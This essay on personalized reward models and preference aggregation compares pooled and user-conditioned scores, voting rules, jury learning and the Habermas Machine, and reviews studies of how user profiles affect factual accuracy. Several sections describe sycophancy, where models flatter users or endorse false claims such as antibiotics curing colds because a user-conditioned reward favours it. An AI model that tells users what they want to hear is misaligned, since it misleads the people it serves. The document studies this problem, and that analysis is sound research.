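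Training on PRISM also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they agreed with and flattered users more. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and sycophancy rose by 0.5 points and attempts to build a personal relationship by 0.6. Replies also became more specific. Participants rewarded all three traits. Replies that scored one point higher on sycophancy got ratings 2.3 points higher, even after adjusting for length and the other traits. This effect appeared when the team grouped the individually trained and pooled models together, so it doesn't depend on personalization.

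The study also measured how consistent participants were by having them rate and rank the same four conversations within a few minutes. The conversation they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 69% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Some of a reward model's prediction error therefore comes from people's inconsistency rather than from stable preferences the model has missed.

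GPT-4o played each participant using their PRISM profile. It picked the participant's favourite of the four models 40% of the time when it read the real conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations with the models. Yet its overall ranking of the models was nearly the same as people's. A simulation can therefore get the average right while missing most of the differences between individuals, which is a problem for the many personalization studies that rely on simulated users.

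### Better predictions without better responses

Even if a reward model finds real individual differences, users may not receive better responses. Rezk and colleagues tested this with Pref-LaMP, a dataset made from the titles and abstracts of research papers. The preferred response is the author's actual title, and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. A language model then writes a new title, which the team compares with the author's own.

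The team steered the language model with reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model generates likely next word fragments, and the system adds a multiple of the reward model's score to each fragment's own score before choosing one. This takes less compute than training a separate language model for every user. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter language model. The last column gives the word overlap between the generated title and the author's, on a scale up to 100.

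| Method | Held-out accuracy of the reward model | Word overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Similar past examples from the author in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe produced equally good titles, although their accuracy differed by 19 percentage points. The alternative version of LoRe was as accurate as the pooled model but wrote worse titles on average, with large differences between training runs. Across all methods, accuracy was slightly negatively correlated with title quality.

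One likely reason is that reward models learn to compare complete responses, whereas guided decoding uses them to score unfinished ones. A reward model that can recognize a good title may not be able to score its first three words usefully. Rezk and colleagues also included a method designed to score partial text, and it did no better. They did not test best-of-N sampling, which avoids this problem by scoring only complete responses.

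Another weakness of the task as a test of personal taste is that a model can often reject the wrong title because it doesn't fit the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. The improvement from including the author's past examples is more encouraging, but they may have helped by showing the language model what titles in the author's field look like. Comparing them with examples from a colleague in the same field would show how much of the improvement was personal.

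### Consequences for the four views

The descriptive reading is compatible with all of these results, since an accurate report of each person's preferences could be nearly the same for everyone on most prompts. But it assumes that there is a preference to report. For the person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, a score of 53 would be the average of three reactions and might not describe anything the person wants.

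When RBD uses a single basis direction, each person's score is the shared score multiplied by a personal number, which is the same formula used to model annotators as differing in reliability. A negative number means that the person reverses the shared ranking. In Community Alignment, this happened in only 13 of 1,000 fits (200 people in each of five runs), whereas half the users in the simulated datasets reverse the ranking.

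Held-out accuracy also can't detect differences between positive reliabilities. Someone with β = 0.5 and someone with β = 2 are both more likely to choose A than B whenever the shared score favours A, so removing the personal numbers doesn't change the predicted winner for either person. The participants could differ a lot in reliability without affecting RBD's null result. To detect such differences, the team would have to check whether personal terms improve the predicted probabilities, for instance from 62% to 88%, and not just the predicted winner.

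User-relative quality has hardly been tested. RBD gives each person one set of weights for all prompts, but a person's circumstances usually matter for only some prompts. For example, whether someone injects insulin affects which diet advice is better for them, but not which birthday message is better. A few such prompts among hundreds would have little effect on average accuracy, even if the difference mattered a lot to the person. The demographic descriptions in *PRISM-X* covered facts such as age and employment, which rarely determine the best answer to a question about abortion or a stressful week.

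The results best support splitting the score into a shared and a personal part, at least for predicting choices. The shared part worked equally well for people the model had never seen. But it transferred poorly from PRISM to Community Alignment, and the traits people rewarded in *PRISM-X* included flattery. The shared part is a good estimate of what people in one dataset tend to choose, but that doesn't mean it measures quality.

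A better dataset for separating taste from error and circumstances would have many people judge the same pairs, then judge some of those pairs again a few weeks later. It would also record any of their circumstances relevant to the prompts.

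## What is given up without a single quality score

With one quality score per response, a developer can compare how well an answer serves two people, count some labels as mistakes, and pick one answer for everyone to read. A user-conditioned score doesn't support any of these uses on its own, even if it predicts every choice perfectly. A developer can recover some of them only by adding assumptions or information from outside the choices.

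### Comparing one person's scores with another's

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score gaps, a developer can take any function c(x, u) and define new scores

r′(x, y, u) = r(x, y, u) + c(x, u).

The added amount can differ between people and between prompts, but it is the same for every response to one person's prompt, so it cancels:

r′(x, A, u) − r′(x, B, u) = r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u).

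Adding the same number to all of one person's scores changes neither the predicted choices nor the training loss. Poddar and colleagues point out that scores of 100 and 50 fit a person's choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. So an answer that scores 3 for Nadia and 1 for Omar doesn't necessarily suit Nadia better. Adding 5 to all of Omar's scores would reverse the comparison and fit the data equally well.

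A developer could compare the gaps between scores, which the added amount doesn't affect, but gaps are ambiguous too. As in the reliability formula, a gap is a person's consistency, β, multiplied by how much more they value one response than the other. A developer can infer only the product from the person's choices, because doubling β and halving all the values changes no prediction. This ambiguity matters more when a developer has to weigh one person's interests against another's.

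Suppose three users, Ana, Ben and Cleo, choose repeatedly between responses A and B.

| User | Picks A | Picks B | Score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 2.20 |
| Ben | 40% | 60% | −0.41 |
| Cleo | 40% | 60% | −0.41 |

The gaps add up to about 1.4 in favour of A, but two of the three people favour B. Adding the gaps treats Ana's preference as more than five times as strong as Ben's. It may be, but if Ana is instead three times as consistent as the others, her 2.20 is a difference in value of only 0.73 on their scale. Ben and Cleo's combined 0.81 then outweighs it, and the sum favours B. More choices between A and B would not show whether Ana's preference is stronger or her choices are more consistent.

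Ben may also waver because he finds the options hard to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?*, a 2026 economics paper, starts from the observation that people choose inconsistently in this situation as well as when options are close in value. Ben might care a great deal which of two explanations of his tenancy agreement is clearer and still find it hard to tell.

One solution is to fix the units by convention, as economists routinely do. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains that utilities estimated from choices need a fixed zero and a fixed scale. Researchers who study school choice often use distance as the scale, measuring how much a student values a better school by how many extra kilometres they would travel to attend it. This puts everyone's scores in the same unit, but the paper warns against adding them up, because distance isn't transferable. Students who gain from a change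 can't compensate the others by giving them kilometres. A kilometre may also be a much greater burden to a student who has to walk.

Another way is to record more than which response the annotator chose. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses the fact that people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to perform as well. But some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within groups such as one annotator's labels. It can help show which of Ana's preferences are strongest, but not whether any of them is stronger than Ben's.

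Extra comparisons also help distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to preference data, reports that two comparisons per annotator are enough under certain assumptions. But the Bradley–Terry version of this result assumes that everyone chooses equally consistently when the difference in value is the same, which is in doubt for Ana.

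Pooled labels don't contain the missing information either, as the Pell Grant example showed. A developer who adopts the quality reading avoids the problem only by assuming that Ana, Ben and Cleo are estimating the same number, which leaves no separate interests to weigh.

### When a false answer is the right prediction

Suppose Omar and Nadia both have colds and ask whether antibiotics will help. Answer A says antibiotics will clear up a cold. Answer B explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Omar believes that antibiotics cure colds and picks A 90% of the time, while Nadia picks B 90% of the time. The table compares three ways of scoring the answers.

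| Scores | Predicted chance that Omar picks A | Predicted chance that Nadia picks A | Choices predicted correctly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, equal for both answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| User-conditioned | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.33 |
| B scores 2.2 higher for both | 10% | 10% | 50% | 1.20 |

The user-conditioned model does best on both measures because it scores the false answer 2.2 higher for Omar. The scores in the last row rank the answers correctly for both people but have the highest loss. If a developer trains a chatbot to produce whatever the user-conditioned model scores highest for each user, the chatbot will tell Omar that antibiotics will cure his cold. This sycophancy is a success by the standard used in training.

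Agreement between annotators also stops working as a check. A developer who believes in a single quality score can conclude from Omar and Nadia's disagreement that at least one of them is wrong, and look up the answer. In a user-conditioned model, u is meant to explain such differences, so the disagreement isn't treated as a sign of error. Checking each person's consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, wouldn't help, because Omar is consistent in his false belief.

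How often this happens depends on how much people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a clear preference for AI that validates its users unconditionally, and participants in *PRISM-X* also rated more sycophantic replies higher. But in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three large preference datasets. They graded how much each response agreed with the user, then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

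These averages are reassuring about pooled models but less so about personalized ones. A difference of 1.5 points could come from a population in which nobody has a strong preference for agreement, or from one in which some people want it and nearly as many dislike it. In the second case, a pooled model would learn almost no preference for agreement, while a user-conditioned model could learn which users want it.

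Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalization directly, though with profiles in the prompt instead of personal reward scores. They gave 14 language models messages that invited agreement with a doubtful claim. Placing a short profile of the invented user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were probably responding to the match between the profile and the claim.

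Personalization doesn't have to work this way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored profiles did not increase sycophancy in every model. For personal questions, it recommends considering how users see themselves while still offering constructive criticism. In the antibiotics example, a chatbot could use what it knows about Omar to explain viruses in terms he will understand. But when a score is trained only on his picks, nothing in the training favors that answer.

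A developer can call Omar's label a mistake by judging the claim, without a single ranking of all responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that first establishes whether the user's claim is valid, then classifies how the response treats it. It has separate categories for religious or value-based claims and for personal experiences that nobody can verify, so it doesn't have to label them true or false. A developer could use a similar grader to give less weight to picks that reward a false claim, while leaving Omar's choices about tone unchanged.

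A quality standard can also be wrong, and being able to call a label mistaken is only useful if the standard is sound. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem and trained a small Llama model on each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the guide rewarded the value and 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite. The effect is small, but it shows that someone can write sycophancy into the definition of a good answer.

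### One answer for everyone

Some outputs can't vary from person to person. A town warning residents about contaminated water prints one notice, and a chatbot needs a default way of answering people it knows nothing about. Shirali and colleagues add cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. With a single quality score, the developer would choose the response that scores highest, but if each person has a separate score, the developer also needs a rule for combining the scores.

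Suppose A and B are two drafts of the notice, and Ana, Ben and Cleo are the residents.

| Rule | Draft chosen | What it assumes about people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | A, by about 1.4 | One point is worth the same to everyone |
| Majority of people | B, by two to one | Nothing about strength |
| Best result for the worst-off person | A or B, depending on the zero points | A common zero as well as a common unit |

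The last rule chooses the option that is better for whoever does worst. Its choice can depend on the added amount c(x, u), even though that amount doesn't change the choices the scores predict for each person. If B scores zero for everyone, A scores −0.41 for Ben and Cleo, so the rule chooses B. If A scores zero for everyone instead, B scores −2.20 for Ana, so the rule chooses A.

Multiplying people's scores, a rule known as Nash welfare, has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but with one person from each half the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the first response, which everyone values equally. Adding 3 to both scores of the person who had 2 and 1 changes the products to 10 and 12. This reverses the ranking, although neither person would choose differently.

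Shirali and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for rules that give each response a combined score based only on people's scores for it. Under mild technical assumptions, such a rule produces the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the data only if it is a weighted sum, apart from an added constant. They recommend equal weights, which amounts to averaging. Their model assumes that everyone is equally consistent for a given difference in value, so the result addresses the unknown zero points but not whether Ana cares more or is only more consistent.

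Majority voting avoids that question, but it gives a mild preference the same weight as an urgent need. It can also produce a cycle, as with the three annotators who ranked responses ABC, BCA and CAB. One solution is a maximal lottery, which chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the result on average. For that cycle, it picks each response a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on this idea. A chatbot can vary its default answers this way, but the town still has to print a single notice.

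When a language model writes the candidates, near-duplicates can also change which one wins. Suppose three of five residents prefer A to B. The model then adds B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B and that only those three residents rank below A. Under the Borda count, which pooled training follows under ideal conditions, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, averaging 70%, so B now takes first place. Some voting rules avoid this problem, and in this example a majority still prefers A to each of the others.

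### Predicting individuals to reach a common result

A model can condition on the person and still give everyone the same output. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied this to online comments, which a website must either leave up or remove for everyone. The dataset had about 108,000 comments, each rated for toxicity by five of its 17,280 annotators. When the team reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 36% of the time.

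The model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment from the text and the annotator's identity and group memberships. A moderator then specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws many such juries from the annotators, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and returns the median of those averages. Using the median limits the effect of large prediction errors for a few jurors. The moderator can also see how many of the juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict.

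Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. Non-White jurors were represented at 2.9 times their rate in a large existing dataset, and non-binary jurors at 31.5 times. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard pooled classifier.

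The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't measure whether the new verdicts are better. Moderators might put people on a jury because those people are likely targets of abuse and so have more at stake, or because they recognize insults that others miss. Moderators who choose for the second reason are treating some jurors as better judges of a shared question, so jury learning is compatible with the quality reading as well as the descriptive one.

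The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group can endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. Each person writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many candidate statements, and a personalized reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election to select statements for the group. The members then rank the selected statements and criticize the winner, and the system writes and selects revised statements in the same way.

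The team's earlier system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), predicted how much each person would agree with 16 candidate statements and combined the scores with a welfare function. A single setting moved this function from the group's average towards the least satisfied member. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, calls it questionable to weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's, and adds that participants could gain influence by exaggerating. The newer system therefore uses only rankings, with a voting rule under which near-duplicate statements cannot distort the result.

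To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were somewhat longer, but people still endorsed them more after the team adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so outperforming them is a fairly modest standard. According to the essay, the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

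Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight minority opinions had in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism. An election doesn't guarantee minorities this much weight, since a majority could outvote them every time. The increase seems to have come from the criticisms, which let minority members explain what was wrong with the first statement.

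The system doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. If all five members of a group believed that antibiotics cure colds, the system could predict their preferences accurately, hold a fair election, and still produce a statement that repeats the error.

### What a pooled score hides

Two of the three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, lean towards B, but pooling their choices gives 57% for A, which looks like a mild general preference for A. A developer with an accurate user-conditioned model can calculate the 57% by averaging the three predictions, but cannot recover the individual predictions from the 57%. Conditioning on the person therefore keeps everything the pooled score would have shown about these choices, and lets the developer combine the predictions by a different rule later.

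The hidden disagreement can be large. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 when the test properly accounted for the labels of people outside the majority. The first score was higher because the standard measure left out many of the people whose labels the classifier got wrong.

Pooling can also produce a common ranking that suits hardly anyone, in real data as well as in invented cases like the medium-length summaries. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated scores for the four answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was each group's second or third choice. The average of the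 groups' scores, weighted by size, was highest for the last answer, "not at all likely", which was the Republicans' first choice. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that, even when every type of user labels every pair, a method that trains a language model directly on the choices can be sure to find the best shared policy only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. They conclude that the way to use all the data is to train a separate reward model for each type and then combine the scores. A developer who wants one answer for everyone may therefore still need to know who gave each label.

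The pooled score did not really solve the problems of comparing people's preferences and choosing for a group, because it applied a voting rule that nobody had chosen and hid the disagreement. Losing the ability to call a label mistaken is more serious, because no way of combining preferences restores it. Disagreement between annotators is a useful but unreliable warning that a label may be wrong, and a developer who conditions the model on the annotator has to replace it with some other check on the facts.

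The argument that conditioning helps minorities also depends on predicting their preferences accurately, and modeling individuals has produced small gains on real preference data. The essay on the Habermas Machine warns that a reward model may misread people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. Their predicted votes could then count against them, whereas a pooled dataset at least contains choices they actually made. The essay suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted votes before the system counts them.

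## Where a shared correct answer still limits personalization

When a developer conditions a reward model on the person, some other check has to catch false answers, and how much it can settle depends on the question. Suppose Omar writes to a chatbot, "I have £1,000 in savings earning 4% a year and owe £1,000 on a credit card at 20%. Should I pay off the card, or lend the money to my brother, who is behind on his rent?" The chatbot has to do some arithmetic, give practical advice, address a question of values and choose a style. If Nadia sends the same message, its reply to her can differ from its reply to Omar in some of these respects but not others.

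### One prompt, four kinds of question

The arithmetic is the same for Nadia and Omar. Ignoring compound interest and repayments, the card costs £200 a year and the savings earn £40. Compared with leaving the money where it is, paying off the card makes either of them £160 a year better off, and an interest-free loan to the brother makes them £40 worse off. The chatbot can show Omar every step and give Nadia only the totals, but it can't tell Omar that the card costs £100 just because he would prefer that answer. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tests language models on factual questions from users with different profiles, and treats the accurate response to a simple factual question as generally independent of who asks. Some questions, such as how much tax a person owes, depend on facts about that person, but they too have one correct answer once the chatbot has those facts.

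Practical advice can vary with a person's circumstances. If Nadia has a permanent job and another £5,000 in the bank, paying off the card is clearly better for her than leaving the money in savings. If Omar's contract ends next month and he has no other way to cover his own rent, he may be better off keeping some cash, even though it costs him interest. Anyone else in Omar's position should get the same advice. His past choices may show that he likes optimistic replies, but the advice shouldn't change because of that, since his job is still insecure.

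Whether he should put his brother's rent ahead of his own debt is a question of values. Two people who know all the figures may still disagree, because one thinks family comes first and the other thinks people should clear their own debts before lending. A chatbot could reasonably help each of them reason from their own values, or set out both views, but it shouldn't change the facts to suit either view. Someone who thinks family comes first still needs to know that the loan means paying £200 in card interest and that the brother may not repay the loan.

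Style can be personalized the most. Omar can have a friendly reply and Nadia a blunt one, as long as the wording doesn't change what they would believe or do. Shortening a reply to "Pay off the card" changes the advice if it drops the condition about having money for rent.

A developer therefore can't sort prompts into four groups and personalize only some of the groups, because Omar's prompt belongs in all four. The separate training pipelines that Coyne proposes for different kinds of question would have to apply to parts of a reply as well as to whole prompts.

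### What individual training can cost a reward model

Training a reward model on preferences that seem to be only about style can damage its judgment of correctness. Dong and colleagues, who proposed measuring a dataset's room for personalization, call this damage the personalization tax. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on a single user's choices, and tested it on RewardBench. This is a public set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, for instance because the other contains a reasoning mistake.

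Extra training on individual users' choices lowered the model's safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. The large losses came from training on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, the two datasets with simulated users, which also made the model much better at predicting the user's choices. Training on human ratings of Reddit summaries hardly changed the safety and reasoning scores or the accuracy of the predictions, because the human annotators mostly agreed with one another.

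Calling this a tax assumes a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the user. Some of the reward models that serve as users in Personal-LLM may favour responses that RewardBench counts as worse. A model that learns to imitate such a user gets better at predicting that user's preferences but worse at judging quality. The P-SOUPS result is harder to explain this way, because none of its users asked for faulty reasoning. Perhaps the model learned to favour short, simple answers, for example, even when only the long answer was correct.

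The loss may differ in size for designs that serve many people with one model. In this test, Dong and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each user, so no other users' labels helped preserve the model's existing abilities. They also compared each model with its state before the extra training, and further training on any narrow dataset can erode other abilities.

The harm done by a less accurate reward model depends on the answers it chooses between. Suppose a language model gets the interest calculation right 95% of the time and writes eight independent replies, from which the reward model picks one. The chance that at least one reply is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If the reward model's scores are unrelated to correctness, it picks a wrong answer 5% of the time. That rate falls to almost zero if it always scores correct answers higher than wrong ones, and rises to about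 34% if it always scores wrong answers higher.

### How personal information can spoil an answer

Most experiments on this subject test personalized generation rather than reward models. In personalized generation, a language model reads information about the user and writes a reply. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFQABench, a benchmark that tests whether a user's history makes these replies less factually accurate.

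PFQABench combines long chat histories for 500 users with 1,000 questions. Half the questions require the history because they ask about something the user has mentioned. The other half are factual questions that link several facts, such as where the director of a film was born. The team looked for factual questions that were close in topic to a user's conversations but could not be answered from them. They define a personalization-induced hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model would have got right without the history.

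Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters received the history in four forms, such as excerpts or a summary. They answered only 9% to 40% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the model and the form. When the team supplied excerpts, accuracy fell as the prompt included more of the history.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The prompts told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, neither of which contained the answers to the factual questions. A model that followed this instruction and said the history had no answer would count as wrong. The questions were also chosen to be confusing, so the results don't show how often personalization misleads people in ordinary use.

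Sun and colleagues also had small language models play students who learned facts from larger ones. Students with personalized teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average. But they told the ordinary teachers to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, and the personalized teachers to answer concisely from the chat history. The fuller explanations could account for the whole difference.

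Preferences can also reduce accuracy when they have no connection with the facts in question. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tested this with PERG, a method that adds a stated preference, such as a liking for concise answers, to multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their main measure is the breakage rate:

breakage rate = 1 − (share still correct with the preference, among questions the model gets right without it).

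The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini, and 26% for the small Mistral 7B. Larger models in the same family generally did better, so today's models may have lower rates.

A breakage rate can be high even if overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right without a preference and 80 right with one, but only 72 questions are right both times. The breakage rate is 8/80, or 10%, although the model gained as many correct answers as it lost. Some of this change could be ordinary variation between attempts. Okite and colleagues also found that models given a preference more often failed to name one of the lettered options, which counts as an error even if the explanation is right.

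The loss of accuracy depended on the combination of preference and question. On TruthfulQA, a set of mostly short questions about common misconceptions, preferences for clarity and brevity caused the fewest errors, while preferences for context or practical examples caused more. Academic questions showed no consistent pattern, but some preferences disrupted the reasoning that led to the answer. If Omar asks for a one-line reply, a model that works out the interest as it writes may get the figure wrong.

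### Settling the content before adapting it

One way to avoid such errors is to answer first and personalize afterwards. In Okite and colleagues' method, Pref-Aligner, a language model answers the question without seeing the user's preference, and a second step then edits the answer to suit the user if needed. This cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's breakage rate from 5.6% to 1.1%. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, the share of answers that were either wrong or ignored the preference fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

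Sun and colleagues intervene inside the language model instead. Their method, factuality-preserving personalized steering (FPPS), compares the model's internal state at one layer with and without the user's history. If h(x) is the state for the question alone and h(x, u) the state with the history, then the history's effect is

v = h(x, u) − h(x).

A small classifier reads the state and estimates the probability p that the history is spoiling a factual answer. In the hard version of the method, the model uses h(x, u) − v whenever p reaches a threshold. This is just h(x), so from that layer on the effect of the history is gone. The soft version adds a correction instead:

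new state = h(x, u) + γ(p − ½)s.

The vector s points from the average state for questions that need the history to the average state for factual questions, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction reduces the influence of the history when p is above one half and increases it when p is below one half. A mixed version uses the soft correction below the threshold and removes v above it.

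The table shows the percentage of correct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that received a summary of the user's history.

| Version | Questions about the user | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47.2 | 17.2 |
| Hard | 37.6 | 80.8 |
| Soft | 48.4 | 20.8 |
| Mixed | 46.4 | 75.2 |

Nearly all the improvement on factual questions comes from switching the history off. The classifier was trained on factual questions where the history made the answers worse and personal questions where it made them better. Because these came from different datasets, the classifier may only have learned to recognize whether a question is about the user.

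That is enough for PFQABench, but Omar's question needs both kinds of answer at once. The advice must reflect his contract, while the interest calculation must not depend on what he hopes to hear. Pref-Aligner has a similar limitation if its first step is given no information about him. A developer could provide Omar's circumstances in the first step and his tastes only in the second. The second step could still delete an important condition while shortening the reply, so any content check should come after the last edit.

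An experiment with human readers similarly separated content from presentation. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, recruited 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated how much they believed true and false political statements on topics such as immigration and inflation. The control group then saw three other participants' answers and could revise their own. The treatment group saw two participants' answers and a message from a bot.

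The bot received the correct verdict on each statement. A separate model predicted the reader's preferred news sources and style of argument, and the bot used these predictions to choose articles and word its message. On a five-point scale, beliefs moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group. One table in the paper swaps these figures, apparently by mistake. About 70% of the treatment group chose to follow the bot at least once, and they also tended to follow people with more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed.

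This shows that a personalized message can correct a false belief, but not that personalization made the message more effective. No participant saw an accurate bot that sent everyone the same message, so accurate information might have worked as well without personalization. The result also depended on someone giving the bot the truth in advance. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot with malicious instructions could spread misinformation.

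### Wrong opinions and personal profiles

Omar may also state a false belief, such as that his card costs £100 a year. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared the effect of such a statement with the added effect of a user profile. Nine language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 999 multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law. They were given each question by itself, then with a message saying that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer, and then with that message and a profile. The profile described an invented person's age, education, income and personality in 100 to 150 words.

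The wrong opinion lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With the profile added, the losses were 15 and 16 points. Most models agreed with the wrong answer about equally often with or without the profile, but Mistral Small agreed less often on the law questions when it had the profile (57%, compared with 68% without it).

So information about who someone is does not automatically make a model more willing to accept that person's mistakes. But Kelley and Riedl assigned the profiles at random, so the profiles were not specifically related to the wrong answers. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the profiles that increased agreement matched the claim, and PFQABench used histories close in topic to its questions. Personal information may therefore be most harmful when it is relevant to the claim. Kelley and Riedl also did not test a profile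 without a wrong opinion, so their experiment doesn't show whether a profile alone lowers accuracy.

They also tested prompts without an answer key, including requests for personal advice and accounts of disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. For each prompt, a language model compared a reply written with a profile to one written without it. In the table, 50% means the profile made no difference.

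| How often the reply with a profile was more… | Personal advice | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Tentative | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting of how the user framed the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The profile softened the models' tone in both cases. With a profile, the models questioned the user's assumptions more often when giving advice, and in the disputes they assigned the writer about as much blame as they did without one. This is close to what a developer would want if tone may vary by person but judgments of fault should not.

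The result was less reassuring in debates, where the reply with a profile was more open to the user's view in 70% of comparisons after the user agreed or disagreed with the model's argument. However, the judge was instructed to treat hedging and lack of confidence as signs of openness, so the difference may again partly reflect tone.

Longer exchanges gave a clearer measure of whether a model changed its position. In ten-round debates with a single model, a profile did not make the model switch sides more often, but arguments that drew on the opponent's personal experience did. Someone's experience can be a good reason to reconsider a contested question. However, personal appeals also swayed the model when simulated users resisted advice that would help them reach their own long-term goals, such as staying within a budget. The model became more likely to support what the users wanted immediately,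 which is harder to defend because they had stated the goals themselves.

### From written answers back to reward scores

Only the study by Dong and colleagues tests reward models. PFQABench, PERG, the nine-model study and the experiment on political beliefs all test personalized generation, so they can't show whether a user-conditioned reward model scores a false answer above a true one. They are most relevant to reward models that are given a description of the user in a prompt, as SynthesizeMe is. Such a model might misjudge an answer for the same reason a chatbot might get it wrong, but that would have to be tested separately.

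The test would be easy to adapt from PERG. A developer could collect pairs of correct and incorrect answers and check whether

r(x, correct, u) > r(x, incorrect, u)

holds for every user u. Among the pairs that the model ranks correctly for a generic user, the share that it ranks wrongly for a particular person would be the reward model's own breakage rate. The pairs should match in style as closely as possible, or the test would partly measure how much each person likes long or confident answers.

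The same remedies are less likely to work in both cases, because the errors can have different causes. If Omar asks for a short reply and the chatbot gets the interest wrong, it has failed by his own standard, since he still wanted the right figure. A more capable model should make this mistake less often. But a reward model that scores a false answer higher because Omar keeps picking such answers has not failed at its task, and a more capable one might predict that preference more accurately.

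### Developers' rules and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI distinguishes between what its models may infer from a user and what the user has to request. Its Model Spec, a public document on how the models should behave, combines hard rules that users cannot override with defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says models may adapt defaults about tone and style to the context without being asked. Defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, so that they don't "quietly drift based on vibes". An earlier version of the document, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists user history among the things that can implicitly change defaults about tone and style.

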